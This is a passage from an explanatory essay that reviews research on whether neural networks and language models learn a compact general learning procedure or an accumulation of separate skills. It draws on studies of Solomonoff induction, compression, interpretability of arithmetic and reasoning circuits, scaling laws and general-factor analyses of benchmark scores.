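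In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried to train a universal predictor directly. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict the outputs, which were up to 256 symbols long. They proved that the networks' predictions would converge to Solomonoff's under ideal conditions, including unlimited data, unlimited running time, and a network that can represent and learn those predictions.

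The study compared five network designs, each in three sizes. One was the transformer, and the other four were recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward. The recurrent designs were a plain version, the LSTM (whose memory lasts longer), one with a stack as extra memory, and one with a tape. Each network trained on 64 million sequences. Larger networks generally did better, and errors grew with the length of the program that generated the sequence.

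The networks succeeded most clearly in a separate test, where they trained on sequences generated by random suffix trees. The AIXI approximation used these trees as its hypotheses, and context tree weighting computes the exact Bayesian mixture over them. The largest transformer matched the predictions of context tree weighting, and the largest LSTM came close. The trees went up to 24 levels deep, so there were far too many to store one by one, and the transformer must have learned some shared procedure for combining them. This is good evidence that training can produce a compact learner, at least for one narrow family of patterns.

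Transfer was weaker. Grau-Moya and colleagues report only "a small increase in accuracy" when transformers trained only on random programs were tested on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. The LSTMs transferred best to the suffix trees.

Transformers also did badly on sequences four times as long as those in training, even when the type of task was familiar. A network that had identified the program generating a sequence should have kept predicting well after 256 symbols. But the failure may come from how transformers keep track of position rather than how they infer patterns. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee that their networks are universal. They also note that random programs, unlike books, code and conversations, seldom resemble tasks people care about.

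### The dispute over language models

Language models train on that kind of human material. Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, set out to prove that they approximate the universal predictor anyway. The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. A model's predictions can encode any text. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and a token with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten, so well-predicted text has a short code.
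2. A program made of the model's weights, this code, a count of the tokens to decode and a random seed will print the text and then continue it with the model's own output.
3. If the reference machine already contains the weights, the program needs only the code, the count and the seed.
4. The weights 2⁻ᴸ of these programs, where *L* is a program's length in bits, add up to some total. Solomonoff's prior adds up the weights of all programs that print the text, so the model's total can't exceed it.
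5. Better training shortens the code, which raises the model's total.

These steps don't show that the model's total comes close to Solomonoff's. For example, a total could rise from 0.01 to 0.02 and still be far below a limit of 0.9. Wan and Mei assume that the two totals are close in order to draw conclusions about next-token predictions. The rest of the calculation shows that predictions derived from the model's total roughly match the model's own, which is unsurprising because Wan and Mei constructed that total from the model.

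The first four steps would also work for a predictor that had learned nothing and gave every token the same probability. The third step builds the model into the reference machine, which for a model with 70 billion parameters removes about 1.1 trillion bits from the program. Text like the training data then counts as simple because the machine already contains a model of it. The proof therefore shows how a language model can serve as part of a universal predictor, but not that the model itself is close to universal.

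No network could be universal in the strict sense. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) presents a version of an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam made in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, there is a program that runs the predictor and builds a sequence of bits by always adding one to which the predictor gives a probability of 50% or less. For a language model, that program would have to include the model, so the sequence is hardly simple. Putnam's argument doesn't rule out a network that learns every pattern that a reasonably short program can produce.

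Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, reject the comparison with Solomonoff induction. They point out that the training loss has no term for program length. A model minimises the loss by matching the probabilities in the training data, whatever process produced them, so any preference for short programs has to come from the data or the network's design. "Shannon" refers to Claude Shannon, whose information theory measures statistical regularity. A compressor that counts frequencies treats the digits of pi as random, although a short program can print them.

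The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Zenil and colleagues accept that a network could learn something like Solomonoff's method. They argue only that the loss doesn't guarantee it, and they describe Wan and Mei's construction as compatible with this argument.

They also tested 26 language models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters. They listed 177,591 rules for producing sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2, such as repeating "01" forever, and gave shorter rules more weight. They then compared each model with a code that only counts how often each digit has appeared. A mixture that gives this code a weight of one-tenth can never fall more than log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits behind it. On their worst sequences of 24 digits, all the models fell further behind. The best trailed by 4.5 bits, the median by 36.5 and the worst by 128. Giving all three digits equal probability would have taken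 only 38 bits in total, so the worst model must have given very low probability to many of the digits that appeared.

The 3.32-bit limit is somewhat arbitrary, because a mixture that gave the counting code a weight of one-thousandth could trail it by 10 bits. In longer runs of 256 digits, three models settled at 7 to 13 bits behind, which is consistent with such a mixture, but three others kept falling further behind. The researchers also had to discard the probability that the models assigned to tokens other than the three digits, which was as high as 83% in one case. The results are still evidence that models of this size don't handle simple sequences as Solomonoff's predictor would.

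A preference for short programs doesn't always help, either. In another experiment, Zenil and colleagues showed several predictors the first 16 bits of a sequence and tested them on the next 64. Averaging equally over all the rules that fit the first 16 bits got 75% of the next bits right, while giving shorter rules more weight got 65%. A small transformer trained only on those 16 bits got 54%, but the first two methods had the advantage of being given a list of rules that included the correct one.

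In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) finds a different flaw in the comparison. Solomonoff's theory describes prediction within a single sequence, whereas a language model trains on a large collection of texts and then predicts new ones. Young's version starts with some weight on every possible reference machine and shifts weight towards machines on which the training texts have short programs. As the collection grows, the average excess error per text falls to zero. AIXI left open where a good prior comes from, and Young's version offers an answer, which is that the learner gets it from data. But the method isn't computable, and the prior it learns could be as complicated as the training data.

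### Rare tasks and untried actions

Real training always leaves some error. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) examines where that error can accumulate. Suppose a task makes up one millionth of the training sequences, and a network loses 10,000 bits more than the ideal mixture on each of the task's sequences. The network's average loss rises by only 0.01 bits per sequence, which would be easy to miss. The ideal mixture would need only about 20 bits to identify the task.

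Li and Teng proved that this is a general problem. If a network's average loss is η bits above the ideal, its extra error on a task that makes up a share *w* of training can be as large as about η/*w*, even though its average extra error across the training mix is only about η. If the shares follow the universal prior, each additional bit in a task's shortest program doubles the possible extra error.

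This could explain why language models do well on average but fail on unusual problems, although a collection of separate skills with gaps would produce much the same pattern. Li and Teng proved only that this pattern is possible, using an artificial predictor that guesses at random after a rare opening. Real networks may spread their errors more evenly. Li and Teng see the result as a reason to add synthetic examples of rare but important tasks to the training data.

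The problem can get worse when the system also acts, as Suwandi (2026) shows in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*. In the earlier example, an agent with two buttons has only ever pressed the left one. A network trained on its history could predict the results of pressing the left button perfectly and still predict anything for the right one. If it happens to predict a large reward for the right button, an agent that plans with this network will press it. Planning therefore tends to lead the agent to actions whose rewards its model overestimates.

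The effects of rare tasks and rare actions on the error can multiply. If a task makes up a thousandth of the training data, and the agent now takes some action a thousand times as often as it appears in the data, the extra error can reach about a million times η. The task's rarity adds nothing, though, if all tasks look identical up to the moment of the prediction. So a network that comes close to Solomonoff's predictor on its training data may not be a good substitute for the predictor inside AIXI.

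### Compression and the size of the weights

A good predictor is also a good compressor, so researchers can test a predictor's generality by using it to compress different kinds of files. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model trained on text, to compress a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, pieces of photographs and recorded speech. The table gives each compressed size as a percentage of the original.

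| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general-purpose) | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| LZMA2 (general-purpose) | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 |
| PNG (designed for images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC (designed for sound) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Transformer with 3.2 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |
| Chinchilla, with its weights counted | 14,008 | 14,048 | 14,021 |

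Chinchilla compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC, while the small transformer more than doubled the size of both. Chinchilla's weights were fixed and it processed only 2,048 bytes at a time, so it must have adapted to each piece using only that piece. Delétang and colleagues think it possible but unlikely that its training text included some images or sound in encoded form. If it included none, this result is some of the best evidence that a language model contains a learning procedure that works far outside language.

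However, decompressing the file requires Chinchilla's weights, which take up 140 gigabytes. If they are included, one gigabyte of data becomes just over 140 gigabytes. On speech, Chinchilla's files are smaller than LZMA2's by about 9% of the original size, so it would have to compress roughly 1.6 terabytes before the space saved made up for the weights.

Much smaller networks can beat standard compressors even when their weights are counted in the compressed size. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, trained transformers of at most 40 megabytes on 165 gigabytes of text, images, sound or mixtures of these. The best result on new recordings was compression to 49% of the original size, compared with 54% for FLAC. But the networks did badly on kinds of data they hadn't been trained on. Those trained on a mixture compressed each kind in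 it nearly as well as networks trained on that kind alone, but adding images or text to the training data didn't improve compression of sound. At this size, the networks seem to have learned several separate skills. Chinchilla, whose ability was broader, had several thousand times as many parameters.

Whether a trained model is compact also depends on what you count. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) describes a way to send data without sending any weights. Sender and receiver start with the same untrained network and the same training program. The sender encodes the first few examples using the network's poor early predictions, both sides train on those examples, and the sender uses the improved network to encode the next few. With this method, a network that recognises handwritten digits compressed the labels of its training images to 2.1% of their original size.

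By this measure, a language model consists of its short training program and its encoded training text. Even at one bit per token, the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3 would take up nearly two terabytes, far more than the weights of its 70-billion-parameter version.

Neither figure measures the size of the procedure that adapts to new data, which could be a small part of those weights or depend on most of them. Delétang and colleagues found that gzip shrank the weights of one small transformer by only 8%, but gzip exploits repeated strings and would miss most other kinds of simplicity. Shaw et al. (2026), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, changed the training objective to reward short descriptions. On an algorithmic task, the new objective favoured a simple solution that generalised well, but standard training methods failed to find such a solution from a random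 start.

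## What is found inside trained networks, 2022 to 2026

Researchers can also look for a core directly by examining the inside of a trained network. A network processes its input in layers of units called neurons, whose outputs, known as activations, feed into later layers. Researchers record the activations for different inputs, change some of them and see how the network's answers change. If the network still adds correctly after they switch off a group of neurons, those neurons weren't necessary for addition.

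### A network that adds by rotation

The clearest case of a compact mechanism comes from a transformer with only one layer. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained it to add numbers from 0 to 112 as if on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 20 makes 7 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible problems. It soon memorised those but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, it began to get nearly all the other problems right.

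The network had learned to turn each number into an angle, add the two angles, and compare the total with the angle of every possible answer. It does this at five speeds. At speed 14, for example, adding 1 to a number increases its angle by 14/113 of a circle. With inputs *a* and *b*, a possible answer *c* scores cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113) at speed *k*, and the network adds up each answer's scores for all five speeds.

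The correct answer scores 1 at every speed, but one speed isn't enough to identify it. At speed 14, an answer that is 8 too high is off by almost a full turn (112/113), so it scores 0.998. At speed 35, the same answer is off by nearly two and a half turns and scores −0.99. If all five speeds count equally, the correct answer totals 5 and this wrong one totals 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues checked this explanation by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any of the five speeds made its predictions clearly worse. Keeping only the five speeds reduced its loss by 70%, so the rest was only noise. A few lines of trigonometry describe what the network does, even though its more than 200,000 weights could easily store all 12,769 answers in a table.

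The network did start with something like a table, memorising the training examples during the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000 it gradually built the rotation method alongside the memorised answers, and then it lost those answers. The researchers had added a penalty for large weights, and the rotation method needs smaller weights than the table does. Without this penalty or something similar, the network never switched. Zenil and colleagues had objected that nothing in a language model's training loss rewards short programs. In this experiment, the penalty favoured the simpler method.

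But finding a compact method for one skill does not show that a network has a compact general core. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) calls the mathematics behind the rotation method "elegant, but specific to the modular addition task". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that even on that task, earlier researchers found qualitatively different mechanisms when they changed the training settings.

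### A bag of heuristics

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, along with many other things. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues examined four such models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and found that they use a much messier method. To find which parts of a model mattered, they gave it a problem such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced some of its activations with those from another problem, such as 21 + 17. A part mattered if replacing its activations changed the answer.

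In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, roughly 1.5% of each layer, were enough for most of the model's arithmetic. One neuron responds to subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and makes every number in that range more likely. Another might respond whenever the first number is even. Each of these heuristics makes the correct answer only slightly more likely, but together they usually make it the most likely one. Researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to a heuristic of this kind.

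The researchers then switched off the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems the heuristic covered, and by less on other problems. The model could often still get the answer because several other heuristics applied to the same problem. About 45% of the neurons important for each of the four basic operations were not important for any of the other three.

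This is accumulated competence on a very small scale, within a skill that has a short and well-known algorithm. Unlike the clock network, the language models showed no sign of moving beyond it. Nikankin and colleagues examined versions of another model, Pythia, saved at different points in its training. Heuristics already accounted for most of the arithmetic performance of the earliest version that was good at arithmetic, and later training mostly added more of them.

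The result may depend partly on how the models split numbers into tokens. Llama 3 treats each whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so its input doesn't contain the separate digits that people use when they carry. A model that uses a token for each digit might learn a different method. The researchers also had to define the types of heuristic themselves, so they may have missed patterns that people don't easily recognise.

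### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a similar mixture of approximate and exact rules in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so they built a substitute model out of 30 million *features*, which more often correspond to one recognisable concept. They traced how the features influence one another, then tested the results by changing the activations in Claude itself.

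When Claude adds 36 and 59, it uses two paths at the same time:

- **Rough size:** Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
- **Last digit:** Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got this answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Claude had learned to explain addition from people's explanations, which gave it no information about its own method.

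The feature for adding 6 and 9 is a tiny piece of memorised knowledge, but Claude uses it in many places. In a table of astronomical observations, it helps predict that a measurement that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes ended at minute 45. It also helps predict the year in academic citations. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, and Claude gets the last digit of the year by adding the 6 in the volume number to the 9 in 1959, the year before the first volume. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998.

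Other studies suggest that models reuse arithmetic in this way. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports that neurons in three Llama models mostly follow the same heuristics whether a problem appears in symbols, words or code, though less consistently for division. In tests of 13 models, *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) found that models tended to be right on the problems where a shared group of number-related neurons had the most influence on the answer.

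So a model can reuse its accumulated pieces in contexts other than the one where it learned them. But this reuse isn't a general core, because something else in Claude has to recognise that a citation requires addition and find the numbers to add. Lindsey and colleagues leave explaining how this happens to future work.

Claude also reuses features across languages. The researchers asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They identified 27 features in the parts of the calculation that seemed common to all three languages, and 20 of them were active for all three prompts. They then replaced the features for "opposite" with the features for "synonym" from an English prompt, and Claude gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language it had been asked. It evidently doesn't learn about opposites separately in each language.

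Sharing was also more common in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different alphabets, as one would expect if larger models replace separate skills with shared ones. However, Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they publish are their successes. A mechanism spread over thousands of weak features would be much harder to detect.

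### Orbits without gravity

A model can also predict very well without learning the explanation a scientist would look for. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later derived those ellipses from a law of gravity that also explains much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would also learn the law of gravity. They trained a model with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly, with an *R*² above 0.9999 (1 would be perfect).

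Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The researchers trained the model further on examples of this force, then had it predict more forces. If it had been using Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough, but its predictions were poor. The researchers used a program to search for the formula that best described the predictions, and got a different one for each of five groups of solar systems. None resembled Newton's law, and three didn't include distance. When they gave a simpler learner the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered the correct law every time.

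Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model had learned "piecemeal heuristics rather than a compact world model", which may be too strong. The simulation left out the pull of planets on each other, so each planet follows an ellipse, and a model could predict the ellipses with a compact method that doesn't use force. A planet's own mass, one of the quantities in Newton's formula, has almost no effect on its orbit, so the training data contained little information about it. The five strange formulas might just be what the search produces from bad predictions. Still, a model that understood gravity should at least have learned that the force depends on distance.

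Their experiment with the board game Othello is less open to this objection. Models trained on lists of moves nearly always produced legal ones. When the researchers trained the models further to reproduce the whole board, the models often got pieces wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same next moves as the real one. The models had kept roughly as much information as they needed for the task they were trained on.

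A network's design can change what it learns. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier network that did recover the law of gravity from orbital data, but it had Newton's laws of motion built in. People had supplied part of the answer, as they did when they gave GPS its problem spaces. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) investigates why an ordinary transformer fails and how such built-in assumptions affect which kind of model it learns.

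### Removing what a model has memorised

Karpathy's proposal to remove a model's knowledge and keep its "cognitive core" predicts that the two can be separated. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried something similar on OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

If changing a model's weights slightly in some direction worsens its predictions on many different texts, those weights do something widely useful. If the change worsens predictions on only a few passages, the average loss hardly changes, and the weights may store those passages. The researchers estimated these effects from about 20 million tokens of text, then removed the directions that mattered least on average from three of the model's layers. The table gives the model's scores afterwards as a share of its original scores.

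| What the model had to do | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answer questions using a text that contains the answer | 93–99% |
| Answer factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Recite memorised passages | 3–16% |

The model reasoned almost as well as before but lost nearly all its ability to recite memorized text, as the compact picture predicts. Its recall of facts declined by an amount in between, with the largest losses on rare facts. Its accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%, but its accuracy on the largest cities of countries stayed about the same.

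Removing the weights used for memorised text also impaired the model's mathematics, which is consistent with the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found. In a word problem about three cities with 20, 80 and 160 sheep, the edited model wrote out the same correct reasoning as the original but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues warn that the weights they removed might contain a precise mechanism that few texts require, as well as memorised sums.

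The result gives Karpathy some support, but it doesn't show that the remaining core is small. The researchers didn't edit most of the model's layers, and even the edited layers kept the directions that contributed most. The model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. A stronger test would be to remove most of the weights and check whether the model still reasons well.

### One reasoning system or several

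Even if reasoning is separate from memory, it could be one general system or several specialised ones. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons shared across 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning (mathematics, logic and code), physical reasoning and reasoning about people.

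For every problem, the researchers wrote a second version with a small change that altered the answer, such as 86 + 16 instead of 86 + 15. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the difference and picked the top 0.1% for each task. Two tasks of the same kind shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks of different kinds. The researchers then disrupted the top neurons for one task and measured accuracy on the others.

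| Disrupted neurons | Drop in accuracy on tasks of the same kind | Drop on tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Reasoning about people | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| All | 25.9% | 2.5% |

This is good evidence against a single set of circuits that does all the reasoning. But mathematics, logic and code use many of the same neurons, although they look very different on the page, so the models aren't collections of unrelated tricks either. They seem to have a few fairly broad systems, each used for many tasks.

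The method could easily miss a general mechanism, though, because it scores neurons by how differently they behave in the two versions of a problem. A neuron that behaves the same way in both scores zero, even if it is necessary for solving the problem, and a general problem-solving procedure might consist largely of such neurons.

Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, isolated one kind of reasoning even more precisely. They asked two models whether short arguments were valid. One argument says that a desk is pink, and that the desk is pink whenever it is cool, so the desk must be cool. This is invalid because a desk can be pink without being cool. At each layer, a model's activations for a token form a list of about 4,000 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. They searched for the fewest dimensions that would preserve the model's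 answers when they discarded all the others.

A single dimension was enough at one middle layer of Google's Gemma-4-12B, while Alibaba's Qwen3-8B needed two. The result also held for arguments made of nonsense words. Removing only these dimensions left the models doing little better than chance on logic, but they could still multiply, recall lists of words and answer factual questions about as well as before.

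Kean and Boix-Adsera interpret this as "core machinery for logic". A simpler explanation is that the dimension holds the model's answer about whether the argument is valid. That answer takes one bit to record, and at about these layers a simple test could already read the correct answer from the activations almost perfectly. Earlier layers, where the models were presumably still computing the answer, needed more dimensions. If so, keeping only this dimension would preserve the answer but not the machinery that produced it.

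They also describe contrary evidence from Gurnee and colleagues, who in 2026 identified a small set of representations that seems to act as a shared workspace. Models use it when they report on something or reason flexibly, but can parse text and make routine inferences without it. This is closer to a general core than anything else found inside a language model. It is also compatible with what Han and colleagues found, because specialised systems could exchange results through such a workspace. But the workspace might contribute little competence of its own.

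### Accumulation as a formula

A model's average loss falls smoothly as it grows, roughly as a power law, so each tenfold increase in parameters reduces the loss by about the same percentage. If models mostly accumulate skills, their overall progress should instead come in jumps, one for each new skill. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows how a large number of jumps can add up to a smooth curve.

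They assume that knowledge comes in separate pieces, which a network either has or lacks, and that each prediction depends on one of them. Networks learn the most frequently used pieces first. The excess loss, meaning the gap between a network's loss and that of one with every piece, then follows in three lines:

1. The *k*th most common skill is needed with probability *p*(*k*) = *c* × *k*⁻⁽ᵅ⁺¹⁾, where *c* and α are constants.
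2. A network with the first *n* skills has excess loss proportional to the total probability of the rest, which is about ∫ₙ^∞ *c* × *k*⁻⁽ᵅ⁺¹⁾ d*k* = (*c*/α) × *n*⁻ᵅ.
3. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to the total number of parameters *N*, so the excess loss is proportional to *N*⁻ᵅ.

The researchers confirmed that this is possible by training small networks on 500 artificial subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. The networks learned each subtask quite suddenly, and generally learned the common ones first, but the average loss fell smoothly.

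They then measured an α of 0.083 across six Pythia language models of different sizes. A seventh, larger model didn't fit the curve. With this α, a model needs about 4,200 times as many parameters to halve its excess loss. The theory also predicts that the frequency of skills falls with their rank to the power of −1.083. To test this, the researchers took 10,000 predictions by the smallest model and grouped those that seemed to rely on the same weights. In one group, the model was continuing a numerical sequence. The sizes of the groups fell with their rank to the power of about −1.24, and the researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

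The two numbers are therefore consistent, but they imply very different amounts of accumulation. These figures follow from the formula in the first line:

| Power | Skills needed for half of all predictions | Skills needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| −1.083 | about 2,400 | about 630 billion |
| −1.24 | 10 | about 8,400 |

If the first value is right, nothing like a compact core could account for what a model does, but if the second is right, a handful of very common skills would account for much of it. The measurement is far too rough to show which value is right.

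The smooth curve is only weak evidence for the theory, since other theories also predict a power law. One derives it from the number of dimensions along which the data varies, without assuming separate skills. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces. Most predictions in the Pythia models improved gradually over several sizes, so under the theory they would have to depend on many pieces at once. Skills may also build on one another, which the formula ignores. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory accurately predicts the effect of adding parameters but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls during training.

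### Small models and chosen tasks

These findings may not apply to the largest systems. Nanda and colleagues say that larger models use more circuits to solve much harder problems, and that their own analysis took a lot of manual work. Researchers also tend to choose tasks with a single short answer and a mechanism they might recognise.

The objection is strong against the clock network and the orbit model, which learned only one kind of data. It is weaker against the arithmetic heuristics, which Nikankin and colleagues also found in a model with 70 billion parameters. It is also weaker against the separation of kinds of reasoning, which appeared in all six models that Han and colleagues tested. GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, couldn't do the reasoning tasks. It had separate neurons for language but no clear division between kinds of reasoning, so this division seems to come with ability.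 Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more between languages than a smaller model did. If both trends continue, larger models will have less duplication within each kind of thinking but won't necessarily merge the different kinds.

A more serious problem is that most of these experiments used tasks the model had to answer immediately. Newer models often write thousands of words of reasoning first, and this can change the method they use. A model that adds by heuristics when it answers immediately can still carry digits correctly when it writes out each step. Reinforcement learning might also have taught such models a general way of choosing steps, checking them and starting again when they fail. An experiment that examines only the next token would probably not detect it.

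## Why models that are good at one test are good at others, 2023 to 2026

Outside researchers can't examine the weights of most leading models, but they can compare their test scores. A *benchmark* is a standard set of questions or tasks, such as graduate-level science questions or software bugs to fix. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. A correlation of 1 would mean that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 would mean that the two orders were unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks of the same type, such as two on mathematics, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different types, such as mathematics and coding.

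Models that are good at mathematics are usually good at coding too. A compact core would explain this, but many separate skills can produce the same correlations.

### What a general factor is

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He suggested that a single general ability, which he called *g*, caused this. His work led to *factor analysis*, a method for finding a few unobserved quantities that could account for the correlations among many tests.

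A test's *loading* on a factor is its correlation with that factor. If there is only one factor, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Suppose tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and puzzles have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Vocabulary and arithmetic should then correlate at 0.72, vocabulary and puzzles at 0.63, and arithmetic and puzzles at 0.56. When some tests in a large set correlate much more strongly than this rule predicts, they probably have something else in common, and researchers add a second factor.

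Many studies use a related method, *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation among the test-takers. If *K* tests all correlate with each other at *r*, this sum, called the first component, accounts for (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)/*K* of the variation. In people, it typically accounts for 40 to 60%, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

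Random scores also have a largest component, so researchers need to rule out chance. In *parallel analysis*, they shuffle each test's scores among the test-takers, which removes any real correlation between tests. They keep only the components of the original scores that are larger than nearly all of those from the shuffled data.

A factor that passes this check is still only a summary of correlations. A share index rises when most share prices rise, but it doesn't push them up. Krakauer therefore distinguishes *g* as a statistical regularity, which is well established in people, from *g* as a single capacity that causes the regularity, which psychologists still dispute.

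### A general factor without a general ability

In 1916 another psychologist, Godfrey Thomson, showed that a general factor can appear where no general ability exists. Suppose there are 1,000 possible abilities, and a separate coin toss decides whether a person has each one. Each test draws on a random 700 of them, and a person's score is how many of those 700 they have.

Any two tests share about 490 abilities, because the second test draws on 70% of the 700 in the first. The correlation between their scores is the fraction of the variation they share, which is 490/700, or 0.7. With twelve such tests, the first principal component accounts for 72.5% of the variation, or (1 + 11 × 0.7)/12. A psychologist would find a very strong general factor in these scores, although no ability matters more than any other and none affects the rest.

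Thomson's abilities are accumulated competences, and they produce much the same correlations between tests as language models do. The example needs a lot of overlap, since tests that each drew on a random 10% of the abilities would correlate at only 0.1. Tests of chemistry and programming could share 70% of their requirements, even if that seems like a lot, because both require a model to understand written questions, follow instructions and keep track of several facts at once. Abilities could also help one another develop, as Hanson suggested in his debate with Yudkowsky, which would also make scores rise together without a core.

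### How many factors language models have

An early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), seemed to show that language models have no single general factor. It analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, interpreted as comprehension, predicting text and reasoning, which accounted for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variation. Models further trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on reasoning but lower on predicting ordinary text, which is one reason the analysis separated these factors. However, the sample was small and included several sizes of the same few models, and the three factors fitted the data poorly.

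The 27 tasks also correlated at 0.56 on average, so a first principal component would account for at least 58% of the variation. Burnell and colleagues used a method that divides the variation among factors so that each task belongs mainly to one, which hides how much the tasks have in common. Their data therefore differ less from later results than the three factors suggest.

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found one general factor across 591 models. Larger models tended to score higher on it. Ilić and Gignac thought the factor reflected achievement, meaning acquired knowledge and skill, more than intelligence. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, and Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, also found a single factor. *AGC-Bench* (2026) found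 one dominant factor even among tests of creativity, and it remained after adjusting for the models' reasoning ability.

| Study | Models | Tests | Factors kept | Variation held by the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 1 | about 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 1 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 1 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 1 | 79% |
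| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 areas of creativity | 1 | 81.5% |

The number of factors depends partly on the rule for keeping them. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon et al., 2025) found eight skills in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks, but it used a looser rule than parallel analysis. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor explains almost 70% of the variation, but that up to three components are larger than chance would produce.

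Small factors can still be useful. Zhu tried to predict models' scores on each of four benchmarks of paid work and tool use from their scores on the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variation, and three factors accounted for 81%. The gain was small and disappeared with some other prediction methods, but it suggests that a single number misses some useful information, even though parallel analysis kept only one factor.

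*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used answers to individual questions to compare six possible structures for the abilities of more than 4,000 open models. The chosen structure has a general factor plus a separate factor for each of six benchmarks. A structure with only six unconnected factors predicted the models' answers almost as well, but could not explain why the benchmarks correlate. Larger models were better in general, though progress on one benchmark sometimes went with losses on another.

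*SkillEval* (Arda, 2026) estimated separate skills for 3,811 models from 9,523 questions. Using these estimates to choose a model for each question cut costs by more than 60% and improved results, so the skill profiles are useful. But much of the saving could come from sending easy questions to cheap models, which would work even if models differed in only one ability.

### Krakauer's rise and fall

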